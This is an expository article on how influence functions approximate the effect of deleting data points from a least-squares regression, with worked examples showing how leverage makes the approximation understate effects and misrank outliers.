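# Estimating the effect of removing data points from a linear regression: where influence approximations fail

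## What it means to remove a data point from a regression

Linear regression describes how a response, such as a household's profit, varies with one or more covariates, such as the household's access to credit. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit such a model, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Each data point contributes a term to that sum, so refitting the model without a few points generally changes the coefficients.

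Deleting a chosen group of points and refitting the regression gives the exact change in the coefficients, and it takes only a moment. But when nobody knows in advance which group to delete, there can be too many to try. A data set of 400 points contains over a billion groups of four, and *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) puts the time needed to try them all at over 33 years, at one second per fit. Influence functions avoid refitting by using only the original fit to estimate how far the coefficients would move, with a first-order (straight-line) approximation. The estimate is often close, but for some quite ordinary data sets it is badly wrong, and examples small enough to check by hand show why.

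### Who asks the question

Analysts ask how removing data points would change a regression when they worry that a handful of records drives a conclusion. Broderick and colleagues re-examined a randomised trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) that covered over 16,500 households in Mexico. They regressed business profit on an indicator for whether a household was in the treatment group. On the full data, access to credit appeared to lower profit by 4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88, so the trial had found no clear effect either way. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of 0.4 dollars, and removing 15 households changed it to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

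Fifteen households matter in practice because surveyors fail to find some people, others refuse to answer, and records get garbled, and these problems rarely occur at random. The population that a policy will reach also differs a little from the one in the study. A small standard error does not rule out sensitivity to a few points, because standard errors shrink towards zero as the sample grows, while the change from deleting the 1 per cent of points whose removal alters the estimate most does not. Broderick and colleagues show that this holds even when the model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers. They advise reading such results as less likely to carry over to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them.

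In machine learning, the data points are training examples, and the quantity of interest is some part of a trained model's behaviour. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had been absent. Researchers call this kind of analysis training data attribution. Finding the exact answer requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. This makes an approximation attractive, but it also makes the approximation's errors hard to measure. Least squares is convenient for studying those errors because the exact answer takes little computation.

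### Least squares, residuals and leverage

Take $N$ data points. Point $i$ has a response $y_i$ and a column of $P$ covariates $x_i$; if the model includes an intercept, one of the covariates equals 1 for every point. Ordinary least squares estimates the $P$ coefficients as

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(y_i - x_i^\top \beta\right)^2 .$$

Stack the covariates as the rows of an $N \times P$ matrix $X$ and the responses as a vector $y$. As long as no covariate is a linear combination of the others, the minimisation has a single solution:

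$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

With one covariate and no intercept, the model is a line through the origin and the matrix formula reduces to $\hat\beta = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. This case can be worked by hand and shows most of what can go wrong. The running example has four points $(x, y)$: (1, 30), (1, −30), (2, −5) and (2, 0). The sum of squares is $1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10$ and the sum of products is $30 - 30 - 10 + 0 = -10$, so the slope is −1.

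The fitted value at point $i$ is $\hat y_i = x_i^\top \hat\beta$, and the residual is the observed response minus the fitted one, $r_i = y_i - \hat y_i$. Since the coefficients are linear in $y$, so are the fitted values:

$$\hat y = H y, \qquad H = X (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top .$$

Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix because it turns $y$ into $\hat{y}$. Its $i$-th diagonal entry, $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, is the leverage of point $i$. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, interprets leverage as a rate of change. If $y_i$ rises by one unit, holding everything else fixed, the fitted value at point $i$ rises by $h_i$. For a line through the origin, the leverage is $h_i = x_i^2 / \sum x_j^2$, which gives the following values for the running example.

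| Point $(x, y)$ | Fitted value | Residual $r_i$ | Leverage $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 30) | −1 | 31 | 0.1 |
| (1, −30) | −1 | −29 | 0.1 |
| (2, −5) | −2 | −3 | 0.4 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0.4 |

For instance, moving the third point from (2, −5) to (2, 5) changes the slope from −1 to 1. The fitted value at that point rises by 4, from −2 to 2, which is 0.4 times the rise of 10 in the response because the point's leverage is 0.4.

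The leverages in the table add up to 1, the number of coefficients. In general they add up to $P$, so the average leverage is $P/N$. An off-diagonal entry $h_{ij}$ of the hat matrix, the cross-leverage, measures how strongly the response at one point moves the fitted value at another. Ding uses these entries to show that leverage lies between 0 and 1. The hat matrix is symmetric and equals its own square, so

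$$h_i = h_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}^2 \ \ge\ h_i^2 ,$$

and only numbers from 0 to 1 are at least as large as their own squares. The same identity implies that a point with leverage close to 1 has cross-leverages close to 0 with every other point. Its fitted value depends almost entirely on its own response.

Leverage depends on the covariates and not on the responses, so two regressions with the same covariates but different responses have the same leverages. Which covariate values are extreme depends on the model. For a line through the origin, leverage grows with the distance of $x_i$ from zero. If the model has an intercept, leverage grows with the distance of $x_i$ from the covariate mean. With several covariates, a given distance raises leverage more in directions where the data vary little.

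A point with high leverage is not necessarily influential. Carnegie Mellon's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) give an example with a cloud of points whose fitted slope is 1.96. Adding a point far out on both axes but in line with the rest raises the slope only to 2.00. Adding a point that lies well off the line, though neither coordinate is unusual, lowers it to 1.69.

A point with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself and so shrinks its own residual, which means a small residual does not show that a point agrees with the others. If the errors are uncorrelated and share a variance $\sigma^2$, the residual at point $i$ has variance $\sigma^2(1 - h_i)$, which goes to zero as the leverage $h_i$ approaches 1.

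### Quantity of interest and removal effect

Removing data from a regression changes most of the numbers it produces. The quantity of interest is the one number whose change the analyst wants to track, such as a coefficient or a prediction. An analyst who cares about statistical significance can instead choose an endpoint of a confidence interval and check whether the removal moves it across zero.

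Write $\hat\phi$ for the quantity of interest on the full data and $\hat\phi_{-S}$ for its value after deleting a set of points $S$ and refitting. The removal effect of $S$ is

$$\hat\phi - \hat\phi_{-S} ,$$

the full-data value minus the refitted value. A positive removal effect means that the quantity falls when the points go. Papers differ on the sign; Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, use the one given here, while Broderick and colleagues subtract the other way round. In the microcredit trial, where the estimate went from −4.55 to 0.4, the removal effect of the single household is −4.95.

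If the quantity of interest in the running example is the slope, deleting (2, −5) leaves three points with a sum of squares of 6 and a sum of products of 0. The new slope is therefore 0, and the removal effect is $-1 - 0 = -1$. This is an exact refit, a term that also covers algebra that gives the identical answer without rerunning the regression. Either way, the remaining points must still determine all the coefficients. If the deleted point has a leverage of exactly 1, they don't, and the removal effect has no definite value.

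### Data weights and the influence function

Deletion looks like an all-or-nothing operation, which leaves calculus no way in. Data weights supply one. Give each point a weight $w_i$ and minimise the weighted sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \left(y_i - x_i^\top \beta\right)^2 .$$

A weight of 1 keeps the point and a weight of 0 deletes it. At a weight of one half, the point's squared error counts half as much. The quantity of interest is a function of the weights, and lowering one weight from 1 to 0 moves the fit continuously from the original to the exact refit without the point.

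The influence function is the slope of that path at its start, which is the derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to the weight at weight 1. The wider statistical literature uses the term for the effect of adding a tiny amount of mass at any possible data value, observed or not, and usually scales it to be $N$ times larger, but the idea is the same at an observed point. Extending the slope in a straight line from weight 1 to weight 0 gives a first-order estimate of the point's removal effect, called its influence score. Because the weight changes by exactly one unit, the score equals the derivative under the sign convention above. In least squares, the score is the product of the point's residual and a term that depends only on the covariates, both of which are available from the original fit.

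The slope at weight 1 may not predict the value at weight 0, because the relationship between them can be nonlinear. Lowering a point's weight reduces both its contribution to the fit and the total weight of evidence that contribution is measured against. Each further reduction therefore acts on a fit that the data constrain less. A straight-line extrapolation assumes these conditions stay as they were at weight 1, when the point was fully present.

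If the point (2, −5) has weight $w$ and the others have weight 1, the weighted sum of $xy$ is $-10w$ and the weighted sum of $x^2$ is $6 + 4w$. The fitted slope is therefore $-10w/(6 + 4w)$, a nonlinear function of $w$ whose derivative at $w = 1$ is −0.6.

| Weight on (2, −5) | Fitted slope | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.83 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | −0.63 | −0.70 |
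| 0.25 | −0.36 | −0.55 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

The two columns nearly agree when the point's weight is reduced slightly. For full removal, the linear approximation gives the influence score of −0.6, which is only 60 per cent of the true effect of −1. The gap arises because removing the point reduces the sum of squares in the denominator from 10 to 6.

In the microcredit trial, the bend is negligible. The regression has only an intercept and a yes-or-no covariate, so a household's leverage is one divided by the number of households in its arm of the trial, which is tiny. The one decisive household had a large effect because its profit was so far from its group's average. Its influence score implied that removing it would raise the estimate by 4.95 dollars, from −4.55 to 0.40, and the refit gave 0.4. An influence score can therefore be accurate even when the removal effect is large, provided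 that the point's leverage is small.

### Where the idea came from

The use of weights goes back to a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel's *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (1972). The ordinary jackknife omits each observation in turn and recomputes the estimate to gauge its variance and bias. Jaeckel observed that omitting an observation gives it zero weight, and instead reduced its weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction went to zero. Jaeckel credits Frank Hampel's 1968 work with the same derivative, under the name "influence curve". In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) described it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional" and showed how to use it to judge an estimator's robustness to small changes in the data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, worked with full deletion.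 Cook's diagnostic measures how far the whole set of coefficients moves when one point is deleted, relative to their confidence region. It can be computed from the original fit alone, whereas refitting without each point in turn would bring the total to $N + 1$ regressions. Cook used it to single out 1951 in a series on US employment from 1947 to 1962, although that year had neither the largest standardised residual nor the highest leverage. Koh and Liang (2017) used the derivative in machine learning to approximate the effect of deleting a training point, treating deletion as a small reduction in the point's weight. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining without the point. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) connected the statistical and machine-learning work through a single linear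 approximation in the data weights, which covers the deletion of any number of points.

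## Estimating the effect of removing one point

In least squares, the influence score of a data point differs from the exact effect of removing it by a single factor, one minus the point's leverage. Anyone who can compute the score can therefore also compute the exact effect.

### Deriving the influence score

At the minimum of the weighted sum of squares, its derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. For any set of weights, the fitted coefficients $\hat\beta(w)$ therefore satisfy

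$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, x_j \left(y_j - x_j^\top \hat\beta(w)\right) = 0 .$$

Suppose the weight on point $i$ changes slightly. The sum shifts by $x_i r_i$ per unit of weight, and the coefficients have to move to bring it back to zero. Differentiating with respect to $w_i$, with all weights at 1, gives

$$x_i r_i - X^\top X \, \frac{\partial \hat\beta}{\partial w_i} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial \hat\beta}{\partial w_i} = (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i r_i .$$

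The influence score for coefficient $p$ is the $p$-th entry of this vector. Writing $[\,\cdot\,]_p$ for row $p$ of a matrix,

$$s_i = a_i r_i, \qquad a_i = \left[(X^\top X)^{-1}\right]_p x_i .$$

The multiplier $a_i$ is the amount by which coefficient $p$ rises when $y_i$ rises by one unit. Huang and colleagues call it a "leverage-like term", but unlike leverage, it can be negative and depends on which coefficient the analyst tracks. In a regression with an intercept and one covariate, the multiplier for the slope is $(x_i - \bar x)/\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2$, so a point at the covariate mean has a score of zero for the slope, however large its residual. If the quantity of interest is a prediction at covariates $x_*$, then $x_*^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}$ replaces row $p$ and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

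Adding the point (1, 1) to the four points of the running example raises the sum of squares from 10 to 11 and the sum of products from −10 to −9, so the slope becomes $-9/11 = -0.818$. The new point has a residual of $1 + 0.818 = 1.818$ and a leverage of $1/11$. The multiplier for a line through the origin, $x_i / \sum x_j^2$, is also $1/11$ for this point, so the score is $1.818/11 = 0.165$. Removing the point returns the slope to −1, so the exact effect is $-0.818 - (-1) = 0.182$.

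### Deriving the exact effect

Let $A = X^\top X$, and let $\hat\beta_{-i}$ be the coefficients after deleting point $i$. Deleting the point subtracts $x_i x_i^\top$ from $A$ and $x_i y_i$ from $X^\top y$, so the refitted coefficients satisfy

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)\,\hat\beta_{-i} = X^\top y - x_i y_i .$$

The original coefficients satisfy $A\hat\beta = X^\top y$. Subtracting $x_i x_i^\top \hat\beta = x_i \hat y_i$ from both sides gives

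$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)\,\hat\beta = X^\top y - x_i \hat y_i .$$

The difference between these two equations is

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)\,(\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-i}) = x_i (y_i - \hat y_i) = x_i r_i .$$

The influence score solves the same equation with $A$ in place of $A - x_i x_i^\top$, so its only error comes from leaving the deleted point in the matrix. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) describes the same difference for a wider class of models. Influence functions use the curvature of the loss on the full data, while one step of Newton's method uses the curvature on the remaining data. In linear regression, squared-error loss is quadratic, so a single Newton step gives the exact refit.

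Inverting a new matrix for every point would be slow, but the change to $A$ is a rank-one update, meaning that the subtracted matrix is the product of a column and a row. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1} x_i x_i^\top A^{-1}}{1 - h_i} .$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_i$, and using $x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i = h_i$, reduces the right-hand side to $A^{-1}x_i / (1 - h_i)$. Hence

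$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-i} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i r_i}{1 - h_i},$$

and the exact removal effect on coefficient $p$ is $s_i/(1 - h_i)$, the leverage-corrected score. For the point (1, 1), this is $0.165/(1 - 1/11) = 0.182$, as in the refit. The factor $1 - h_i$ is the same for every coefficient and every prediction.

Ding also shows that $r_i/(1 - h_i)$ is the point's deleted residual, its distance from the fit made without that point. The exact effect is therefore the multiplier $a_i$ times the deleted residual. In the example, the line fitted without (1, 1) predicts −1 at $x = 1$, so the deleted residual is 2 and the exact effect is $2/11 = 0.182$. The score uses the ordinary residual of 1.818, which is smaller because including the point moves the line towards it.

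Dividing the influence score by $1 - h_i$ gives the exact effect only when the quantity of interest is linear in the coefficients, as a coefficient or a prediction is. The squared error at the deleted point is quadratic in them. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) works out this case because an attacker can use a model's error on a record to judge whether the training data included it. In the sign convention used here, the influence score for the point's own squared error is $-2 r_i^2 h_i$ and the corrected score is $-2 r_i^2 h_i/(1 - h_i)$. The exact effect is the corrected score plus a further term, $-r_i^2 h_i^2/(1 - h_i)^2$. At (1, 1), removal raises the squared error from 3.31 to 4, an effect of −0.69. The influence score is −0.60 and the corrected score is −0.66.

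### What happens between full weight and removal

The same algebra covers partial removal. If a fraction $t$ of point $i$ goes, so that its weight falls from 1 to $1 - t$, the matrix becomes $A - t x_i x_i^\top$ and the right-hand side of the difference equation becomes $t x_i r_i$. The effect on coefficient $p$ is then

$$\frac{t\, s_i}{1 - t h_i} .$$

At $t = 1$ this is the exact removal effect, and its slope at $t = 0$ is the influence score $s_i$. The denominator shrinks as $t$ grows, so the path steepens, reaching a slope of $s_i/(1 - h_i)^2$ at $t = 1$. Extrapolating linearly from $t = 0$ therefore gives the right sign but too small a magnitude whenever the leverage and the effect are both nonzero.

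The size of the shortfall depends on nothing but leverage. As a share of the exact effect, it is

$$\frac{s_i/(1-h_i) - s_i}{s_i/(1-h_i)} = h_i .$$

For partial removal, the relative error is $t h_i$.

| Leverage | Exact effect divided by score | Error at full removal | Error at half removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% | 45% |

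The error formula does not include the residual or the number of data points. More data reduces the error only because it usually lowers each point's leverage.

Adding higher-order terms to the approximation reduces its error slowly when leverage is high. The exact effect is the sum of the geometric series $s_i(1 + h_i + h_i^2 + \dots)$, and the influence score is its first term. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that each further order of the Taylor expansion adds the next term of this series, so an approximation of order $k$ has a relative error of $h_i^k$. Two terms leave an error of 1 per cent at a leverage of 0.1, but ten terms still leave an error of 35 per cent at 0.9.

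A point can have a leverage of exactly 1, for example when a regression has an indicator variable for each village and one village contains a single household. The household's residual is zero, so its score is zero and the coefficients do not move as its weight falls. At a weight of exactly zero, the data no longer determine the village's coefficient. *How does AMIP work for regression when the weight vector induces colinearity* (2021) finds similarly that when removing a group of points makes the regressors collinear, the coefficients vary smoothly as the weights approach zero, and the regression breaks down only at zero. It adds that this behaviour is special to linear regression.

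### Computing every effect from one fit

An analyst can get the exact effect of removing each point in turn without refitting the model at all:

1. Fit the regression once and keep the residuals and the inverse of $X^\top X$.
2. For each point, multiply row $p$ of the inverse by $x_i$ to get $a_i$, and compute the leverage $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$.
3. Multiply $a_i$ by $r_i$ to get the influence score.
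4. Divide the score by $1 - h_i$.

For the five points of the extended example, the procedure gives the following results.

| Point $(x, y)$ | Residual | Leverage | Influence score | Exact effect | Slope after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 30) | 30.82 | 0.09 | 2.80 | 3.08 | −3.90 |
| (1, −30) | −29.18 | 0.09 | −2.65 | −2.92 | 2.10 |
| (2, −5) | −3.36 | 0.36 | −0.61 | −0.96 | 0.14 |
| (2, 0) | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −1.29 |
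| (1, 1) | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −1.00 |

The correction matters most for (2, −5). Its influence score implies that removing the point would change the slope from −0.82 to −0.21, but the slope actually becomes positive. An analyst who checked only the scores would wrongly conclude that removing this point doesn't change the sign. The scores in the table add up to zero, apart from rounding. This is true of any least-squares fit, because $\sum x_i r_i = 0$, and it makes a convenient check on the code. The exact effects generally do not add up to zero.

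Fitting the regression takes on the order of $NP^2 + P^3$ operations. The leverages add about $NP^2$ more, so computing the exact effects takes roughly as much work as a second fit. Huang and colleagues give a bound of order $NP^3$ for the exact effects, but the formula above does not need the extra factor of $P$, and that factor does not appear in their timings either. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 covariates, a laptop-class processor took 0.03 seconds for the method based on influence scores and 0.05 seconds for the one based on exact single-point effects.

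Statistical software has long offered the exact effect of removing a point. For a single coefficient, this is called DFBETA, which the University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* defines as the full-data coefficient minus the coefficient without the point, the sign convention used here. A DFBETA changes with the units of the variables, so analysts who want to compare coefficients often divide it by a standard error that uses the error variance estimated without the point. The result is called DFBETAS. The source code of the statistical language R computes its deletion diagnostics from a single matrix factorisation of the fitted model. When a point has a leverage of 1, the code sets its residual to exactly zero, since rounding error divided by zero would otherwise produce an infinite value.

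The uncorrected score is more useful outside least squares, where no formula gives the exact refit and each deletion may require optimising the model again. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) extends the correction to models such as logistic regression by dividing the score by one minus a generalised leverage, but this only approximates the refit.

### How understatement changes the ranking

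If every point had the same leverage, the score would understate every effect by the same percentage and still rank the points correctly. The microcredit regression comes close, since all households in the same arm have the same leverage. In most regressions leverage varies, so the score understates some effects more than others.

Take two points, A and B, whose scores have the same sign, and suppose that A has the higher leverage. The score puts B first while the exact effect puts A first whenever

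$$1 < \frac{s_B}{s_A} < \frac{1 - h_B}{1 - h_A} .$$

If A has a leverage of 0.05 and B has 0.01, the upper limit is 1.04, so the order changes only if the two scores are within about 4 per cent of each other. If the leverages are 0.5 and 0.1, the limit is 1.8, so B's score can be 79 per cent larger than A's even though removing B has a smaller effect.

The scores can rank points in the wrong order. Suppose the covariates are those of the original four-point example, but the responses change so that the points are (1, 4), (1, −6), (2, 0) and (2, −4). The slope is again −1. The point (1, 4) has a score of 0.5 and (2, 0) has a score of 0.4, but their exact effects are 0.56 and 0.67. An analyst using the scores to find the single deletion that lowers the slope most would pick (1, 4), although deleting (2, 0) lowers it more.

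Hu and colleagues show that this can happen in a broad family of regressions. They look for the single point whose removal raises a prediction most, which in the convention used here is the point with the most negative removal effect. In a plotted example, the influence function ranks point 8 first, but removing point 1, which has the highest leverage, changes the prediction more. Their theorem generalises the example under these assumptions:

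- The model has an intercept, and all but two of the points lie exactly on the true line or plane. Point A lies below it by some distance $\varepsilon$, and point B lies below it by $c\,\varepsilon$.
- A has higher leverage than B, and the other points suffice to determine all the coefficients.
- The quantity of interest is the prediction at $(x_A + c\,x_B)/(1 + c)$, a weighted average of the two points' covariates.

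Under these conditions, there is always a value of $c$ for which the influence score selects B even though removing A has the larger effect. The proof first shows that removing any other point cannot raise the prediction, so only A and B need to be compared. As $c$ varies, the ratio of B's score to A's score changes continuously and can take any positive value, so for some $c$ it falls between 1 and $(1 - h_B)/(1 - h_A)$.

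The theorem establishes that failures exist, and says nothing about how often they occur. A special case gives some idea of how wide the window is. If the cross-leverage between A and B is zero, the ratio of scores in the proof is

$$\frac{s_B}{s_A} = c^2\, \frac{h_B(1 - h_B)}{h_A(1 - h_A)} .$$

With leverages of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, the score picks the wrong point for any $c$ between 1.67 and 2.24. With leverages of 0.05 and 0.01, the range narrows to 2.19–2.24, and the two effects are so close that choosing the wrong point hardly matters. The result also depends on the prediction chosen. Hu and colleagues chose one that keeps the algebra simple, but they note that the failure persists over a range of nearby predictions.

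### When influence functions are accurate for linear models

Hu and colleagues argue that influence functions are inaccurate even for linear models because they leave out leverage. This contradicts machine learning papers, which often describe influence functions as accurate for linear models and unreliable for neural networks. The algebra supports Hu and colleagues, since even a linear model's coefficients are not a linear function of the data weights. For least squares, a simple correction makes the estimate exact, and statisticians had published it by the 1970s.

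The usual description is still right when all the leverages are small, as they are in many data sets. The relative error of each score equals the point's leverage, so the average relative error is the average leverage, $P/N$, where $P$ is the number of coefficients and $N$ is the number of points. In the simulated data that Huang and colleagues used for their timings, this is 50/75,000, or less than 0.1%. The average error is large when $P$ is close to $N$.

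A point can have high leverage even when the average leverage is low. A regression with a thousand points and two coefficients has an average leverage of 0.002, but one of its points can still have a leverage of 0.9. A high correlation between scores and exact effects is therefore weak evidence that every score is accurate. The correlation can be high because most points have low leverage, while the score for the most extreme point is badly wrong. That score matters most to an analyst looking for the most influential point.

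Large-sample theory needs a similar condition. Giordano and colleagues prove that the first-order approximation consistently estimates the results of leaving out a fixed number of points, under regularity conditions that limit how much a few points can matter. Ding recounts Huber's related 1973 theorem that, when the errors are independent draws from a non-normal distribution with finite variance, the least-squares coefficients are approximately normal in large samples if and only if the largest leverage tends to zero. A high-leverage point can therefore make the usual confidence intervals unreliable, as well as the influence scores.

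The largest leverage gives the worst relative error of any single-point score. An analyst who computes the leverages to find it can then divide each score by $1 - h_i$ with almost no further work.

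## Recognising an outlier that the influence score misses

When a point's leverage $h_i$ is close to 1, dividing its influence score by $1 - h_i$ can turn a negligible score into the largest effect in the data set. This happens with a single point far from all the others. Huang and colleagues note that such a point can come from a data-entry error, a faulty instrument or heavy-tailed variables. It can determine the sign of a coefficient by itself and still have one of the smallest scores, so an analyst who ranks points by score may never look at it.

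### Why the score shrinks as a point moves away

The score is the product of the residual $r_i$ and the multiplier $a_i$, and both shrink when the point is far away. A distant point pulls the fitted line towards itself, which reduces its residual. Its covariates also make $X^\top X$ larger, which shrinks the multiplier because the multiplier contains the inverse of that matrix. For a line through the origin, the multiplier is $x_i / \sum x_j^2$, which is roughly $1/x_i$ once $x_i^2$ dominates the sum.

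The running example shows both changes. Its four original points, (1, 30), (1, −30), (2, −5) and (2, 0), have a slope of −1. Adding a fifth point at $(L, L)$ gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{L^2 - 10}{L^2 + 10}, \qquad h = \frac{L^2}{L^2 + 10}, \qquad r = \frac{20L}{L^2 + 10}, \qquad a = \frac{L}{L^2 + 10},$$

where $h$, $r$ and $a$ belong to the new point. Its influence score is $ar = 2h(1 - h)$ and its exact effect is $2h$.

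| $L$ | Slope | Leverage | Residual | Multiplier | Influence score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.818 | 0.091 | 1.818 | 0.091 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
| $\sqrt{10}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 3.162 | 0.158 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.909 | 1.818 | 0.091 | 0.165 | 1.818 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 1.998 |

As $L$ grows, the exact effect rises towards 2, the difference between the slope of 1 that the fit approaches with the distant point and the slope of −1 without it. The score peaks at 0.5, when the leverage is one half, and then falls back towards zero. At $L = 1$ and $L = 10$ the point has the same residual and multiplier, and therefore the same score, although removing it has ten times the effect at $L = 10$. No cut-off on the score could separate these two cases, but their leverages are 0.09 and 0.91.

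The straight-line estimate fails because nearly all of the change in slope happens as the point's weight gets close to zero. With weight $w$ on the point (10, 10), the slope is $(100w - 10)/(100w + 10)$.

| Weight on (10, 10) | Fitted slope | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | −0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.65 |

Even at a tenth of its weight, the outlier contributes as much to the sum of squares as the other four points together. Removing that last tenth changes the slope more than removing the first nine tenths. The derivative at full weight reflects only the start of the removal, where the slope changes slowly.

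Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the exact effect in a form that separates the two ways a point can matter. For one covariate and no intercept, it is

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-i} = \frac{x_i r_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2} .$$

The numerator is what the point contributes to the equation that defines the fit, and the denominator is the sum of squares left after the deletion. For the point (10, 10), the numerator is 18.2. Dividing it by the full sum of 110 gives the score of 0.165, and dividing it by the remaining 10 gives the exact effect of 1.818. Deleting the point has a large effect mainly because the point supplies 100 of the 110.

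### When the ranking goes wrong

Underestimating an outlier's effect does not harm a search if the outlier still ranks first, but in the example with $L = 10$ the outlier does not rank first. Suppose an analyst sees the positive slope of 0.818 and asks whether deleting any one point would make it negative.

| Point | Residual | Influence score | Exact effect | Slope after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
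| (10, 10) | 1.82 | 0.165 | 1.818 | −1.00 |
| (1, 30) | 29.18 | 0.265 | 0.268 | 0.55 |
| (1, −30) | −30.82 | −0.280 | −0.283 | 1.10 |
| (2, −5) | −6.64 | −0.121 | −0.125 | 0.94 |
| (2, 0) | −1.64 | −0.030 | −0.031 | 0.85 |

The point (1, 30) has the largest positive score. The predicted slope after deleting it is 0.553, and a refit without it gives 0.550. From this close agreement, the analyst wrongly concludes that no single point determines the slope's sign. Deleting (10, 10) would have changed the slope to −1. Checking the residuals does not help either, since the outlier (10, 10) has the second smallest of the five.

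In this data set, (1, 30) has a higher score than the outlier at every value of $L$. Up to $L = 3.9$ the ranking is right, because deleting (1, 30) lowers the slope more. Above 3.9, the outlier has the larger exact effect. Once $L$ passes 6.3, the outlier is the only point whose removal changes the sign of the slope, so an analyst who refits without the top-ranked point still misses the sign change.

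The leverage-corrected score finds the outlier because it gives the exact change in a coefficient when a point is deleted. It is less useful for estimating the change in the outlier's own squared error. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows that as leverage $h$ approaches 1, the share of this change that each score captures falls towards zero. The share is about $2(1 - h)^2$ for the influence score and $2(1 - h)$ for the corrected score. Deleting the outlier at (10, 10) raises its squared error from 3.3 to 400. The influence score accounts for 1.5 per cent of the increase and the corrected score for 17 per cent.

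### A proof that the score vanishes

Huang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.3 that, in any regression without an intercept, an outlier's score tends to zero as the outlier moves away along a straight line, whatever the number of covariates. Let the outlier be point 1, with covariates $\lambda v$ and response $\lambda c$, where $v$ is a fixed vector of length 1 and $c$ is a positive constant. The outlier moves away as $\lambda$ grows. The other points can be anything, provided they determine all $P$ coefficients on their own.

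Write $A_{-1}$ for the matrix $X^\top X$ without the outlier, $\hat\beta_{-1}$ for the coefficients without it, and $q = v^\top A_{-1}^{-1} v$. The outlier's score for coefficient $p$ is then

$$s_1 = \frac{\lambda^2 \left[A_{-1}^{-1} v\right]_p \left(c - v^\top \hat\beta_{-1}\right)}{(1 + \lambda^2 q)^2} .$$

The score's numerator grows as $\lambda^2$ and its denominator as $\lambda^4$, so the score falls as $1/\lambda^2$. One factor of $1/\lambda$ comes from the residual and the other from the multiplier. The exact effect has the same numerator, but its denominator is $1 + \lambda^2 q$, without the square, so it tends to a constant. That constant is generally not zero unless the outlier lies in line with the other points, that is, unless $c = v^\top \hat\beta_{-1}$.

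The outlier could still rank first if every other score also vanished, but the second half of the proposition shows that another point's score can tend to a non-zero limit. This happens because the outlier's squared error, $\lambda^2 (c - v^\top \beta)^2$, comes to dominate the sum that least squares minimises. In the limit, the outlier imposes the constraint $v^\top \hat\beta = c$. The remaining points determine the part of $\hat\beta$ that the constraint leaves free, and their scores approach their values in this constrained regression.

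Huang and colleagues illustrate this with three points and two covariates. The outlier has covariates $(\lambda, 0)$ and response $\lambda$. The other two points have covariates (3, 4) and (5, 6), with responses 2 and 3 respectively. The quantity of interest is the second coefficient.

For large $\lambda$ the outlier forces the first coefficient to 1. Subtracting the first covariate from each response leaves −1 to be explained by a covariate of 4, and −2 to be explained by a covariate of 6. The second coefficient is therefore

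$$\frac{4 \times (-1) + 6 \times (-2)}{4^2 + 6^2} = -\frac{16}{52} = -0.308 .$$

The point with covariates (3, 4) has a residual of $-1 + 4 \times 0.308 = 3/13$ and a multiplier of $4/52 = 1/13$. Its score tends to their product, $3/169 = 0.0178$, which is the limit in the paper. The other entries in the table follow the same way, and the exact effects come from refitting.

| Covariates of deleted point | Limit of score | Limit of exact effect | Second coefficient after deletion |
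|---|---|---|---|
| $(\lambda, 0)$ | 0 | −0.808 | 0.5 |
| (3, 4) | 0.0178 | 0.0256 | −0.333 |
| (5, 6) | −0.0178 | −0.0577 | −0.25 |

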